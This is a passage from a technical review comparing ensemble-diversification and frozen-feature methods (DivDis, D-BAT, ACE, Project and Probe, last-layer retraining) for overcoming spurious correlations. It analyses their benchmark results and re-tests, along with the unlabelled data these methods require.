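where $\theta$ is the angle between their gradients. This is zero when the gradients are at right angles. DivDis measures dependence across a batch of target inputs, while this formula measures it across tiny changes to one source input. Teney and colleagues use $\cos^2\theta$ as the new penalty. Unlike the earlier dot product, it doesn't reward gradients for pointing in opposite directions. With features from a pretrained network, however, the dot product worked better on Collages, and they write that they do not know why.

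They then add a second penalty, the squared distance between each gradient and its projection onto the directions of natural variation. In the example, $a_1$ and $a_2$ always change together, so both gradients project to $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. The distance penalty is 0.5 for each classifier and falls to zero if the classifier uses both pixels equally. If both classifiers do this, their gradients are the same, and the independence penalty pushes one of them towards $b$.

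This works only if $a$ and $b$ vary separately in the unlabelled pictures. If all three values always changed together, the gradients of $a_1$, $a_2$ and $b$ would all project to $(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13)$, and the method could not distinguish $b$ from $a_1$ and $a_2$. The follow-up therefore loses part of the original advantage of needing no target data. Real source pictures vary in many more ways than this example, so they might be enough on their own. The Collages experiments do not settle this, because the unlabelled pictures included the test images.

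The restriction greatly reduced the number of classifiers needed. Eight classifiers trained with it reached a best-classifier average of 76.2%, while 1,024 trained with the cosine penalty but without the restriction averaged only 71.9%. A further training step removed the penalties and gave each of the eight classifiers only the pixels it relied on more than the other seven did. This raised the average to 84.8%, against an upper bound of 85.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with the table because the follow-up prepared the images differently. On the follow-up's images, the original dot-product penalty averaged only 64.2% with eight classifiers.

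The method also made three models rely on more varied parts of the photograph when answering yes-or-no questions about it. The rank correlation between their maps of important regions fell from 0.68 to 0.59. The best model's accuracy on questions with unusual answers rose from 66.5% to 72.5%. In an experiment with questions of every type, three models showed no such improvement.

Gradient penalties are a practical reason to freeze the network that supplies the features. If several classifiers share a network that is still being trained, it can output several copies of the same feature, and each classifier can use a different one. Their gradients are then orthogonal even though the classifiers all depend on the same property of the image.

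### Project and Probe

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Project and Probe*, also look for different directions in a frozen network's features, but they combine these directions instead of choosing one. The frozen network $f$ turns each picture into an embedding, a list of $D$ numbers (1,024 in their example). The method then has two steps:

1. **Project.** Find the direction in the embedding that best predicts the source labels. Then find the best one at right angles to it, and continue until there are $d$ directions:

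$$\Pi_i = \arg\min_{\Pi_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim S}\left[\ell(\Pi_i f(x), y)\right] \quad \text{subject to } \Pi_i \perp \Pi_j \text{ for all } j < i.$$

2. **Probe.** Describe each picture by its $d$ values along these directions, and train a linear classifier on them with a few labelled target pictures.

The two-feature example shows why combining directions matters. Suppose the embedding is $(a, b)$. In the source data, $a$ and $b$ rise together, so the best direction is $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The only orthogonal direction is $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, which gives 0 for both source inputs and so predicts nothing. Neither direction is $b$, so a method that kept only one of them would fail. A probe with access to both can subtract the second value from the first to get $\sqrt2\,b$.

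The example also shows a weakness, because with a longer embedding many directions would predict nothing on such clean source data, and the source labels could not be used to pick out the useful one. Real features are noisier, so later directions usually still carry some information about the label.

The choice of $d$ involves a trade-off. Let $M$ be the number of labelled target pictures, $w_T^*$ the best linear classifier for the target data and $P_d$ the projection onto the $d$ chosen directions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the probe's error exceeds the lowest possible linear error by at most a constant times

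$$\lVert (I - P_d)\, w_T^* \rVert + \frac{\sqrt{d} + B\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\sqrt{M}},$$

where $B$ bounds the loss. The first term measures how much of the right classifier lies outside the chosen directions. It shrinks as $d$ grows, and it depends on how different the target data are. The second term covers errors from having few labels. Its $\sqrt d$ part is eight times smaller with 16 directions than with 1,024.

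The experiments matched this pattern. One direction worked best when the target data resembled the source data, and more were needed when the target contained only the unusual groups of Waterbirds or CelebA. Chen and colleagues report that, when target labels were scarce, their method improved by 5 to 15% on earlier methods such as standard linear probing, which trains a classifier on the whole embedding. On Living17, a test with unfamiliar subtypes of each class, accuracy rose from 87.1% to 91.2% with one labelled picture per class, and from 98.8% to 99.2% with five. On FMoW, a set of satellite images, it rose from 17.5% to 20.2% with one and from 35.1% to 37.2% with five.

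These figures understate the number of labels used, because Chen and colleagues chose $d$, the learning rate and the regularisation strength using a separate labelled set from the target data. They describe tuning without such data as an open problem. Unlike DivDis, Project and Probe needs no unlabelled target inputs, but it must use its target labels to fit $d$ weights, whereas DivDis uses them only to pick one head.

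### The case for frozen features

A frozen network has to compute each picture's embedding only once, and training a linear classifier on the stored embeddings takes very little computation. Chen and colleagues could complete nearly 30,000 training runs within 24 hours on four ordinary processors, without a graphics card.

There is also evidence that networks trained on spuriously correlated data often already contain the features needed for the intended task. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which background and bird type matched in every training image. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images, but 94% when they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey. This was close to the 95.5% reached by a network trained on grey backgrounds.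 The first network had learned features of the birds but gave too much weight to the background.

This suggests a simple repair. After standard training, Kirichenko and colleagues discard the network's last layer and train a new one on a small set in which every group is equally common. Worst-group accuracy rose on all four of the benchmarks they used for the comparison:

| Dataset | Standard training | New last layer | Group DRO on the whole network |
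|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

A new last layer did about as well as group DRO, except on MultiNLI. The original training data for these benchmarks contained some examples that break the correlation, and the networks had been pretrained on large general datasets. Both probably helped the networks keep the intended feature.

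### What a frozen network may have lost

Pagliardini and colleagues object that a head can use only what its encoder, the network that produces the features, has kept, so a feature is effectively lost if simplicity bias made the encoder discard it. If a cow in the desert and a camel in the desert have the same embedding, every possible head gives them the same label, and no diversity loss or additional target label can change that.

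Encoders discard the intended feature in some cases but not in others. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks without pretraining on pictures with a digit in the upper half and a harder image in the lower half. When the digit predicted every source label, the networks had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new linear classifier on their features could still recognise the lower image well if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but not reliably if it showed a car or truck. The objection therefore holds for at least one case with a complete correlation and a large difference in difficulty, which is the kind of problem D-BAT addresses.

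Encoders pretrained on broad data seem to lose less information. Teney and colleagues ran the Collages images through a frozen ResNet-18 pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Classifiers trained on its features with labels for one image at a time averaged 95.1% accuracy, so all four images remained recognisable. With the gradient penalty and the restriction to natural variation, the best-classifier average reached 85.8% in one configuration, compared with 62.6% for standard training.

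On the tumour images of Camelyon17, the benefit of training diverse classifiers varied widely between encoders. The benchmark's developers had trained ten networks that differed only in their random seeds, and Teney and colleagues trained 12 diverse linear classifiers on the frozen features of each. For one network, accuracy on the unfamiliar hospital rose from 68.4% to 82.5%, so its features contained useful information that its original last layer did not use. For another, accuracy rose only from 60.2% to 63.7%. These figures again assume perfect selection of the best classifier, and the weaker network may still contain useful features that the method did not find. Benoit and colleagues found that the choice of pretraining also matters a great deal for methods based on disagreement.

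A frozen network can also encode a feature too weakly for a new last layer to rely on it. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet tend to follow texture more than shape when the two conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of such a network on images with altered textures, and the share of conflicts in which it followed shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on those images had given 81.4%. The frozen network evidently encoded some information about shape, but much less than a network can learn.

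### Work from 2025 and 2026

A feature can be readable from an embedding even if the network did not use it. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) demonstrates this with pictures of clothing in ten colours. A linear probe could recover the colour from the network's internal activations even when colour had no relation to the label. This is encouraging for methods that use frozen features, because the network had kept a property that its task did not require. But colour is an easy property, so the result is poor evidence about subtler ones that compete with a shortcut.

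It is less clear whether more capable encoders also make features easier to separate. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses linear heads on two frozen encoders, with the stronger encoder's head trained on the weaker model's labels. In its theoretical model, the stronger encoder needs no more dimensions for the task than the weaker one and partly separates the intended feature from the spurious one. This separation is an assumption of the theory, so it isn't evidence that large pretrained networks behave this way.

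*Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) proposes whitening the features before training a probe, which means rescaling and recombining them so that they are uncorrelated and vary equally. This presumably helps when the spurious feature dominates the embedding only because it varies more, but whitening is linear and cannot restore information the encoder discarded.

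*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) avoids the problem by training the network itself several times. After each run, the method records the strongest directions in the network's weights. In the next run, it removes those directions from every update, so the network has to learn something else that predicts the labels. This resembles the projection step of Project and Probe but acts on the weights instead of finished features. The procedure found more diverse features in a case of extreme simplicity bias, but each new set requires a full training run.

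A practitioner can check whether a frozen encoder retains the intended feature by training a probe on labelled examples where that feature conflicts with the shortcut. High accuracy on held-out examples of this kind shows that the feature is available. Low accuracy is ambiguous, because the encoder may have lost the feature or the probe may have had too few labels to find it.

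## What the benchmark results show

On datasets with a complete spurious correlation, DivDis and D-BAT did far better than standard training in the 2022 papers that introduced them. On more ordinary data the gains were mostly smaller, and later tests by other researchers often produced lower scores. Much of the difference seems to come from how the experimenters tuned the methods and which network they started from.

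### DivDis under complete correlations

Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with standard training, group DRO and JTT ("Just Train Twice") on their "-CC" datasets. JTT trains a standard model, then a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. DivDis had two heads and used 16 target labels to choose between them. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score 33% on MultiNLI-CC and 50% on the other datasets.

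| Dataset (label / spurious feature) | Standard training | JTT | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC (bird / background) | 7.0 | 26.5 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
| CelebA-CC (open mouth / lipstick) | 57.0 | 51.2 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA-CC ("attractive" / smiling) | 41.1 | 59.8 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA-CC (wavy hair / high cheekbones) | 71.9 | – | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA-CC (heavy make-up / big lips) | 23.0 | – | 21.7 | 73.5 |
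| MultiNLI-CC (relation / negation) | 22.8 | 40.5 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

Two JTT scores are missing here because the paper's CelebA table seems to have a misplaced row. The table's first JTT entry is the Waterbirds-CC score, and its second is another table's score for the first CelebA task.

The comparison with JTT and group DRO is lopsided, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. Both methods rely on training examples that break the correlation, and these datasets have none. Neither method uses the unlabelled target data that DivDis uses. Their low scores confirm that reweighting fails under a complete correlation, but they don't show that DivDis is the best way to use the unlabelled data.

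A second experiment on Waterbirds-CC is more informative because every method had two predictors. An ordinary ensemble reached 34.8% worst-group accuracy. Choosing its better member with DivDis's selection step raised this to 36.0%, while DivDis reached 82.4%. The selection step therefore contributed very little without training for disagreement. Lee and colleagues' own version of the gradient penalty from Teney and colleagues reached 33.4%. This is a weak test of the penalty because it used only two predictors, whereas the original experiments needed between 8 and 96 classifiers.

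These figures are hard to reconcile with the 7.0% for a single standard model in the table above. Averaging two similar models would not normally add 28 points, so the two experiments probably used different settings.

DivDis did worse than standard training on one task, wavy hair with high cheekbones. Standard training already did fairly well there, which suggests that the spurious feature was not much easier to learn than the intended one. In such cases, a loss that pushes the heads to make different predictions may do more harm than good.

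The Collages pictures have four predictive features instead of two. With four heads, DivDis averaged 73.5% across the four test sets, counting the best head for each. This is close to the 73.7% Teney and colleagues reported for eight classifiers with the gradient penalty. But when Lee and colleagues re-ran the penalty with 16 classifiers, the average was 78.2%, higher than both DivDis and the 72.9% originally published for 16. On larger versions of the pictures, the classifiers in their re-run learned only the digit, while DivDis still averaged about 73%. DivDis had the advantage of unlabelled pictures in which the four images varied independently. Even so, its best head was barely better than guessing at recognising the vehicle on the original pictures, with an accuracy of 53.4%.

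### Ordinary Waterbirds and CelebA

In the ordinary versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, some training examples don't follow the spurious correlation, so reweighting methods can work. The ranking of methods then depends on whether experimenters tune for worst-group accuracy, which requires validation images labeled for both the spurious and intended features, or for average accuracy, which requires only the intended label.

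The entries are worst-group test accuracies in per cent. Lee and colleagues took the scores for competing methods from the earlier paper on JTT. LfF ("Learning from Failure") trains a deliberately biased model and gives more weight to the examples on which that model does poorly. CVaR DRO concentrates on the examples with the highest loss.

| Dataset and tuning criterion | DivDis | JTT | LfF | CVaR DRO |
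|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy | 85.6 | 86.7 | 78.0 | 75.9 |
| Waterbirds, average accuracy | 81.0 | 62.5 | 44.1 | 62.0 |
| CelebA, worst-group accuracy | 55.0 | 81.1 | 77.2 | 64.4 |
| CelebA, average accuracy | 55.0 | 40.6 | 24.4 | 36.1 |

DivDis leads only when the spurious feature is unlabelled. In that setting, it beats JTT by 18.5 points on Waterbirds. When labels for the spurious feature are available, JTT is slightly ahead on Waterbirds and 26 points ahead on CelebA.

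The CelebA score is also poor in absolute terms. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% on the same task, 33 points higher, by retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set. Scores from different papers are only roughly comparable, but this gap is too large to ignore. Someone who knows the shortcut and can label a balanced set of pictures has little reason to use DivDis on data like this. The case for DivDis is stronger when the training data has no counterexamples to the shortcut. Under that condition, its Waterbirds score fell only from 85.6% to 82.4%.

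### D-BAT with unlabelled data from the test distribution

Pagliardini and colleagues reported average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. In the experiments below, the unlabelled data came from the same distribution as the test images. The researchers also tried unlabelled data that differed from the test images, but the gains were generally smaller. Each ensemble had two models, and the researchers kept the one with the higher accuracy on labelled validation data.

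| Dataset | Task | Standard training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | digit shape, with colour as the shortcut | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST pairs | clothing, with a digit as the shortcut | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | vehicle, with a digit as the shortcut | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds | bird, with background as an imperfect shortcut | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Office-Home | 65 kinds of object in a new style of picture | 50.4% | 51.1% |
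| Camelyon17 | tumour tissue from a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |

The first three datasets have a complete correlation, and standard training scored close to chance on them, which is 10% for coloured MNIST and 50% for the paired images. D-BAT found the second feature. On MNIST-CIFAR it classified about three quarters of the vehicles correctly, close to the figure of just over 75% that Lee and colleagues reported for DivDis, so two research groups got similar results from different losses.

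D-BAT's 2.7-point gain on Waterbirds is harder to judge because average accuracy can hide changes in the smallest group. Landbirds make up nearly four fifths of the evenly mixed pictures, so a classifier that always answered "landbird" would score about 79%. Waterbirds on land, the group that matters most, make up about a tenth. Accuracy on them rose by about 27 points if the whole gain came from that group, but did not improve if the whole gain came from landbirds.

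On Office-Home, models trained on product photographs and clip art had to recognise objects in everyday photographs. D-BAT's gain of 0.7 points is within the variation between runs. An average of two ordinary models scored 52.0%, more than the better D-BAT model alone. This dataset has no single obvious shortcut that a second predictor could avoid, which may be why training the models to disagree helped so little.

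Pagliardini and colleagues reject the rival methods JTT and LfF by argument, without testing them, because there are no mistakes to reweight if the first model classifies every training example correctly. They tested two other methods on pictures that paired an easy digit with a harder one, and neither learned to use the harder digit. The first searches a trained network for an unbiased part, but a network that ignores a digit has no part that recognises it. The second, a domain-adaptation method, pushes classifiers towards different weights, but networks with different weights can compute the same function.

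### Tumour images and chest X-rays

Domain-adaptation methods are a better comparison for DivDis than JTT or group DRO because, like DivDis, they use labelled source data and unlabelled target data. Lee and colleagues compared DivDis with five of these methods on Camelyon17, taking the other methods' scores from the benchmark's developers.

| Method | How it uses the unlabelled images | Accuracy on the new hospital |
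|---|---|---|
| Pseudo-Label | trains on the model's own confident answers | 67.7% |
| DANN | makes source and target features hard to tell apart | 68.4% |
| FixMatch | asks for the same answer on altered copies of an image | 71.0% |
| CORAL | matches the statistics of source and target features | 77.9% |
| NoisyStudent | trains a new model on an earlier model's answers | 86.7% |
| DivDis | trains two heads to give independent answers | 90.4% |

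DivDis's 90.4% is a strong score, but different training settings may account for part of its lead. In the experiments of Pagliardini and colleagues, standard training scored 80.3% without any unlabelled images, which is higher than four of DivDis's five rivals. D-BAT's 93.1% doesn't show that it is better than DivDis, because it used unlabelled images from the test hospital, whereas DivDis used the benchmark's unlabelled validation images. With those validation images, D-BAT scored 88.8%.

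Neither paper identifies the features its predictors relied on in Camelyon17. Training for disagreement can accompany a large gain on medical images, but the results don't confirm that one model learned a shortcut and the other learned to recognise tumours.

For a clearer case, Lee and colleagues used chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung have a drain. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it. For patients without a drain, standard training reached 0.717, Pseudo-Label 0.721 and DivDis 0.737. For patients with a drain, all three scored about 0.90. DivDis therefore closed only about a tenth of the gap between the two groups under standard training.

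The X-ray experiment also shows how much the method can depend on prior knowledge. Lee and colleagues selected the unlabelled images so that half of them showed a drain, which required knowing that drains were a problem and which images contained one. A hospital with that information could also try methods that use group labels.

No paper considered here compares DivDis, D-BAT or ACE with domain-adaptation methods on Waterbirds-CC. There is good reason to expect such methods to struggle, though an experiment would be better evidence. A classifier that relies on the background gives confident wrong answers when a bird appears on the background typical of the other class, and methods that train on a model's own answers would reinforce these errors. Matching features between source and target wouldn't necessarily help either, because water backgrounds look much the same in both sets of images,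 as do land backgrounds.

### The 2025 re-test on Waterbirds

Daniels and colleagues tested ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on the ordinary version of Waterbirds. They trained both predictors with the bird label and used test labels to decide which to score on birds and which on backgrounds. The numbers after ACE are the assumed lower bounds on the mix rate.

| Method | Average accuracy on birds | Worst-group accuracy on birds | Average accuracy on backgrounds |
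|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 84.7 ± 2.9% | 51.1 ± 10.2% | 63.1 ± 2.9% |
| D-BAT | 60.2 ± 19.4% | 33.1 ± 23.4% | 68.7 ± 1.5% |
| DivDis | 91.0 ± 3.2% | 67.7 ± 8.1% | 72.9 ± 1.3% |
| ACE 0.1 | 88.9 ± 1.3% | 53.9 ± 12.8% | 74.0 ± 3.6% |
| ACE 0.5 | 92.8 ± 0.4% | 70.9 ± 2.3% | 90.7 ± 1.1% |

ACE with a bound of 0.5 scores highest in every column, but its lead over DivDis on birds is smaller than the variation between DivDis runs. Its clear advantage is in classifying backgrounds, which matters only to someone who wants both concepts, perhaps to measure uncertainty, rather than the bird classifier alone. With a bound of 0.1, ACE's score on the worst group was almost the same as that of standard training.

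The older methods scored well below their original results. DivDis's worst-group score fell to 67.7%, from an original 81.0% to 85.6% depending on tuning. D-BAT scored 33.1% on the worst group, but Pagliardini and colleagues never published a worst-group score to compare this with. Its average accuracy fell from 88.7% to 60.2%. The scores for standard training are close, at 86.0% and 84.7%, so a general problem with the data or the network is unlikely to explain the drops.

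For D-BAT, the two papers used very different settings.

| Setting | Pagliardini and colleagues | Daniels and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 |
| Training length | 300 passes through the data | 5 passes, shared between the two models |
| Weight of the disagreement loss | 0.0001 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate and optimiser | 0.001, SGD | 0.0001, AdamW |
| Tuning | labelled images like those in the test set | no target labels |

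The disagreement loss had 1,500 times more weight in the re-test. As in the two-feature example, a heavy weight can reward a model for reversing the first model's answers. The 60.2% average fits this explanation because it is lower than the score for always answering "landbird". Daniels and colleagues chose the weight using total loss on held-out data, although they describe that criterion as less suitable for D-BAT. When they used it to choose which version of a trained D-BAT model to keep, the results were extremely poor, and they switched to source accuracy for that choice.

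But the heavy weight and short training cannot fully explain D-BAT's low accuracy. In another run with the same settings, Daniels and colleagues gave one predictor background labels instead of bird labels, and D-BAT's average accuracy on birds rose from 60.2% to 89.6%. They suggest that the first model normally learns a mixture of bird and background, which gives the second model a poor reference to disagree with. Even with the background labels, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 50.3%, no better than standard training.

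The lower DivDis score is harder to explain. Lee and colleagues tried 16 combinations of weights and reported scores tuned with labelled target data, while Daniels and colleagues used no target labels for tuning. Lee and colleagues do not state their network or training length for Waterbirds, so readers cannot tell from the two papers how much those choices contributed.

The original scores show what the methods can achieve with labelled data for tuning. The re-test is closer to the situation of someone who has only unlabelled target pictures, but the developers of a competing method ran it, using settings for D-BAT that D-BAT's developers would probably not have chosen.

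Even standard training gives inconsistent results on this benchmark. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.0% in Sagawa et al., 74.9% in Kirichenko et al. and 51.1% in the re-test. This range is wider than the gap between ACE and standard training in the re-test. Readers can compare methods within one of these papers, but differences across papers may reflect the training settings more than the methods.

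### The choice of network

Benoit and colleagues tested DivDis and D-BAT in 2023. They ran the developers' published code with networks that differed in architecture and pretraining, and scored only the better of two predictors. Accuracy on Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home was between 10 and 20 percentage points lower with the second-best network than with the best.

With the second-best network, D-BAT reached 57.1% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC and DivDis reached 49.4%. Given the size of the gap, the best DivDis result was probably below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues published. Adding up to three more predictors did not close the gap between networks.

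No network was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide for choosing one. The network with the highest ImageNet accuracy did badly, and the one with the third-highest failed completely with DivDis on both datasets.

The choice of network can matter more than the choice of training method. On Office-Home, one D-BAT ensemble built on a vision transformer reached 62.6%, compared with 51.1% for the smaller ResNet-18 in the original experiments. In those experiments, D-BAT improved on standard training by 0.7 points. A fair comparison between methods therefore has to tune the network for each one. This takes a lot of computation and again requires a way to recognise a good result without test labels.

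### Tests on ImageNet

Most of these experiments use a few thousand to a few hundred thousand pictures and often only two labels. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) used ImageNet, which has almost 1.3 million training pictures and 1,000 labels. They trained ensembles of five models and averaged their predictions. To save computation, they retrained only the last two layers of a large pretrained vision transformer.

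Rubinstein and colleagues ran one of their tests on ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that earlier classifiers tended to get wrong. A single model scored 37.9% and an ordinary ensemble about 40%. Ensembles trained with the DivDis loss scored 36.3% and those trained with the D-BAT loss 37.8%, so neither improved on a single model. Their proposed method, which encourages disagreement on difficult training pictures, scored 43.0%.

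The likely reason is that the older losses produced hardly any disagreement, and models that almost always give the same answer cannot represent several hypotheses. On slightly corrupted pictures, the five DivDis models gave an average of 1.04 different answers per picture, as did the five D-BAT models. The ordinary ensemble gave 1.09.

This was a demanding test, but not an exact replication. Rubinstein and colleagues trained the D-BAT models together, although its developers recommend training them in sequence. The unlabelled pictures were drawings and other artistic versions of objects from ImageNet-R, unlike the photographs in ImageNet-A. The test also averaged all the predictors, including wrong ones that a DivDis user would discard. The results are good evidence that the losses don't transfer to large datasets without further work, but they don't show whether better tuning would help.

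### Easy conditions in the benchmarks

The strongest results come from tasks with one intended feature and one known shortcut, usually with two possible values each, so two heads are exactly enough. Real photographs can contain many shortcuts, and an ensemble may separate two shortcuts without finding the intended feature. Collages has four features, and DivDis barely learned the hardest one.

The unlabelled data in both Waterbirds-CC and the X-ray experiment are also unusually helpful, because someone deliberately balanced the shortcut in them. A person collecting pictures without knowing the shortcut could not be sure it was balanced.

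Many of the scores are realistic only if choosing a predictor is easy, because the best predictor's score is an upper limit on what a user would get. Benoit and colleagues and Daniels and colleagues used test labels to match or choose predictors, while Pagliardini and colleagues used a labelled validation set. Lee and colleagues came closer to practical use because they chose with only 16 labels, although they also used labelled data for some of their tuning.

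The models were also small. The paired-image experiments on D-BAT used variants of LeNet, a network design from the 1990s, and most of the other image experiments used ResNets. For text, Daniels and colleagues used BERT and, in a separate test on falsified measurements, language models with 350 million and one billion parameters. These experiments don't show whether larger models would separate the features more cleanly or would find more ways to disagree without learning the intended feature.

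A method that scores well on one benchmark may not score well on another, even when the method and its tuning are sound. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared published worst-group accuracies for many methods across datasets. Results on Waterbirds correlated only mildly with those on CelebA. They correlated negatively with results on NICO++, a collection of objects photographed in different surroundings, so methods that did well on Waterbirds tended to do worse on NICO++. Those methods mostly address incomplete correlations, but the same caution is reasonable for DivDis, D-BAT and ACE, which have been compared directly with one another on only a handful of datasets.

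## Where the unlabelled inputs come from

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE all need unlabelled inputs on which the hypotheses disagree. Outside a benchmark, developers have to find such inputs themselves, usually before the system is in use.

### What D-BAT's theorem requires

Pagliardini and colleagues prove in their Theorem 3.1 that D-BAT's second predictor learns a new feature under three conditions. In the notation of the two-feature example, they are:

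- In the source data $a = b = y$, where $y$ is the label, and the inputs $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ are equally common.
- The first predictor gives label 1 the probability $a$, so it ignores $b$.
- The target data are spread evenly over the combinations that the source data lack.

The second predictor that minimises the D-BAT objective then gives label 1 the probability $b$ and ignores $a$.

The proof takes the third condition to mean that $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each make up half of the target data. The first predictor is certain of label 1 on $(1,0)$ and of label 0 on $(0,1)$, so the agreement loss reduces to

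$$-\tfrac12 \ln p_2^{(0)}(1,0) \;-\; \tfrac12 \ln p_2^{(1)}(0,1),$$

where $p_2^{(y)}(a,b)$ is the probability that the second predictor gives to label $y$ on the input $(a,b)$. This is zero only if the second predictor answers 0 on $(1,0)$ and 1 on $(0,1)$. The source labels fix its other two answers, and the result is $b$.

A truth table of the four functions that fit the source data shows how much depends on the target inputs.

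| Input $(a,b)$ | Found in | $a$ | $b$ | $a$ or $b$ | $a$ and $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | source | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0,1)$ | target | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $(1,0)$ | target | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $(1,1)$ | source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If neither middle row occurs in the target data, all four functions give the same answers there, and no disagreement loss can separate them. Having only one middle row is not enough either. Suppose $a$ means a grass background, $b$ means the shape of a cow, and label 1 means "cow". Developers who photograph cows in the desert but no camels on grass have only the middle row $(0,1)$. The second predictor must answer "cow" there. Both $b$ and "$a$ or $b$" do so, but "$a$ or $b$" would also call a camel on grass a cow.

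The requirement grows quickly with the number of features. Ten binary features that always agree in the source data leave 1,022 combinations unseen. Simplicity bias rules out many strange functions in practice, so developers don't need every combination, but they can't tell from the theorem which ones they can omit.

### Data from the deployment setting

Sometimes the right inputs are easy to get. A hospital can supply unlabelled tissue images before it starts using a classifier, and the developers can train on them. Lee and colleagues call their setting close to transductive learning, in which a learner sees the inputs it has to label while it is still training. They model the source and target distributions as different mixtures of the same domains $d$:

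$$p_S = \sum_d w_d^S\, p_d, \qquad p_T = \sum_d w_d^T\, p_d.$$

Cows on sand can have zero weight in the source mixture as long as they have some weight in the target mixture. The model does not cover a domain that has zero weight in both mixtures and appears later.

For broad tasks, it may be unclear which unlabelled inputs to collect. Rubinstein and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to define, let alone obtain, images whose correlations clearly differ from those in ImageNet.

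### Data from a related setting

Pagliardini and colleagues also ran D-BAT with unlabelled data that differed from the test data. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage accuracy of standard training, then of D-BAT.

| Dataset | Unlabelled data in the mismatched run | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | digits 5 to 9 in random colours | 12.3 → 90.2 | 27.1 → 90.1 |
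| MNIST and Fashion-MNIST pairs | digits with clothing other than coats and dresses | 52.9 → 94.8 | 52.9 → 89.0 |
| MNIST-CIFAR | digits with anything except cars and trucks | 50.0 → 73.3 | 50.0 → 58.0 |
| Camelyon17 | images from another hospital | 80.3 → 93.1 | 80.3 → 88.8 |
| Office-Home | artistic pictures | 50.4 → 51.1 | 51.7 → 51.7 |

The two Coloured MNIST runs are not comparable, so the apparent lack of a loss there may not be real. The experimenters removed the digits 5 to 9 from the training and test data of the mismatched run, which made the task easier by leaving five classes instead of ten. On the other datasets, D-BAT kept about two thirds of its gain on Camelyon17 and about one third on MNIST-CIFAR when the data was mismatched. Its gain on Office-Home was very small even without the mismatch.

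Camelyon17 is the most encouraging case because the substitute was realistic, with one hospital's images used in place of another's. Images of the same tissue from two hospitals probably have much more in common than pictures of frogs have with pictures of trucks.

### Telling the two collections apart

The theorem assumes that an input contains only $a$ and $b$. Real source and target inputs usually differ in other ways too. The second predictor can use such a difference, $t$, to make the same predictions as the first on source inputs and the opposite predictions on target inputs. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge this failure.

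Such a rule fits every source label and contradicts the first predictor on every target input, so its ideal D-BAT loss is zero at any mix rate. By comparison, $b$ has zero loss only at a mix rate of 1. Because $b$ never has a lower loss than this rule, D-BAT succeeds only if $t$ is hard to learn.

In the mismatched MNIST-CIFAR run, $t$ was visible in half of every picture, because no source picture contained a frog or a cat. A network could predict from the digit when it appeared with a car or truck, and make the opposite prediction otherwise. The test pictures all show cars or trucks, so this network would follow the digit and score 50%. D-BAT's 58.0% could come from a mixture of that rule and some real ability to tell cars from trucks. Pagliardini and colleagues do not report what the second network learned. Another possible explanation is that pictures of frogs contain too little information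 about trucks.

ACE heads can use the same shortcut. In the falsified-measurement detection task, the entire unlabelled set was harder than the source set. Daniels and colleagues note that this kind of shift makes the heads more likely to disagree even where the two concepts agree. As a remedy, they suggest domain adaptation techniques that penalise differences between the network's internal features for source and target inputs.

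That penalty can be too strong. In the two-feature example, $a$ and $b$ always match in the source data but often differ in the target data. If a shared network kept both features, checking whether $a$ and $b$ match would partly distinguish the two collections. A penalty strong enough to make the collections indistinguishable would therefore force the network to discard $a$ or $b$. A weaker penalty might remove differences in lighting while keeping both features, but Daniels and colleagues leave this to future work.

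### Situations nobody foresaw

If developers can't predict what will change, they can collect varied unfamiliar inputs, train the models to disagree on them, and hope that the models also disagree on the inputs they meet later. Pagliardini and colleagues tested a version of this idea with CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained ensembles of four models on five of the categories and used the other five as unlabelled data. They then ran the models on pictures from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories.

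Ordinary ensembles often gave their preferred label a probability above 0.9 on these pictures. For D-BAT ensembles, most of these probabilities were below 0.7, and accuracy on the original task was only slightly lower, at 91.2% against 92%. Disagreement learned on some unfamiliar pictures carried over to others, which could help a system recognise when to abstain. The experiment could not show whether any member would give the right answer in an unforeseen situation, because the models had only five labels to choose from and the test measured only their confidence.

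### Generated images

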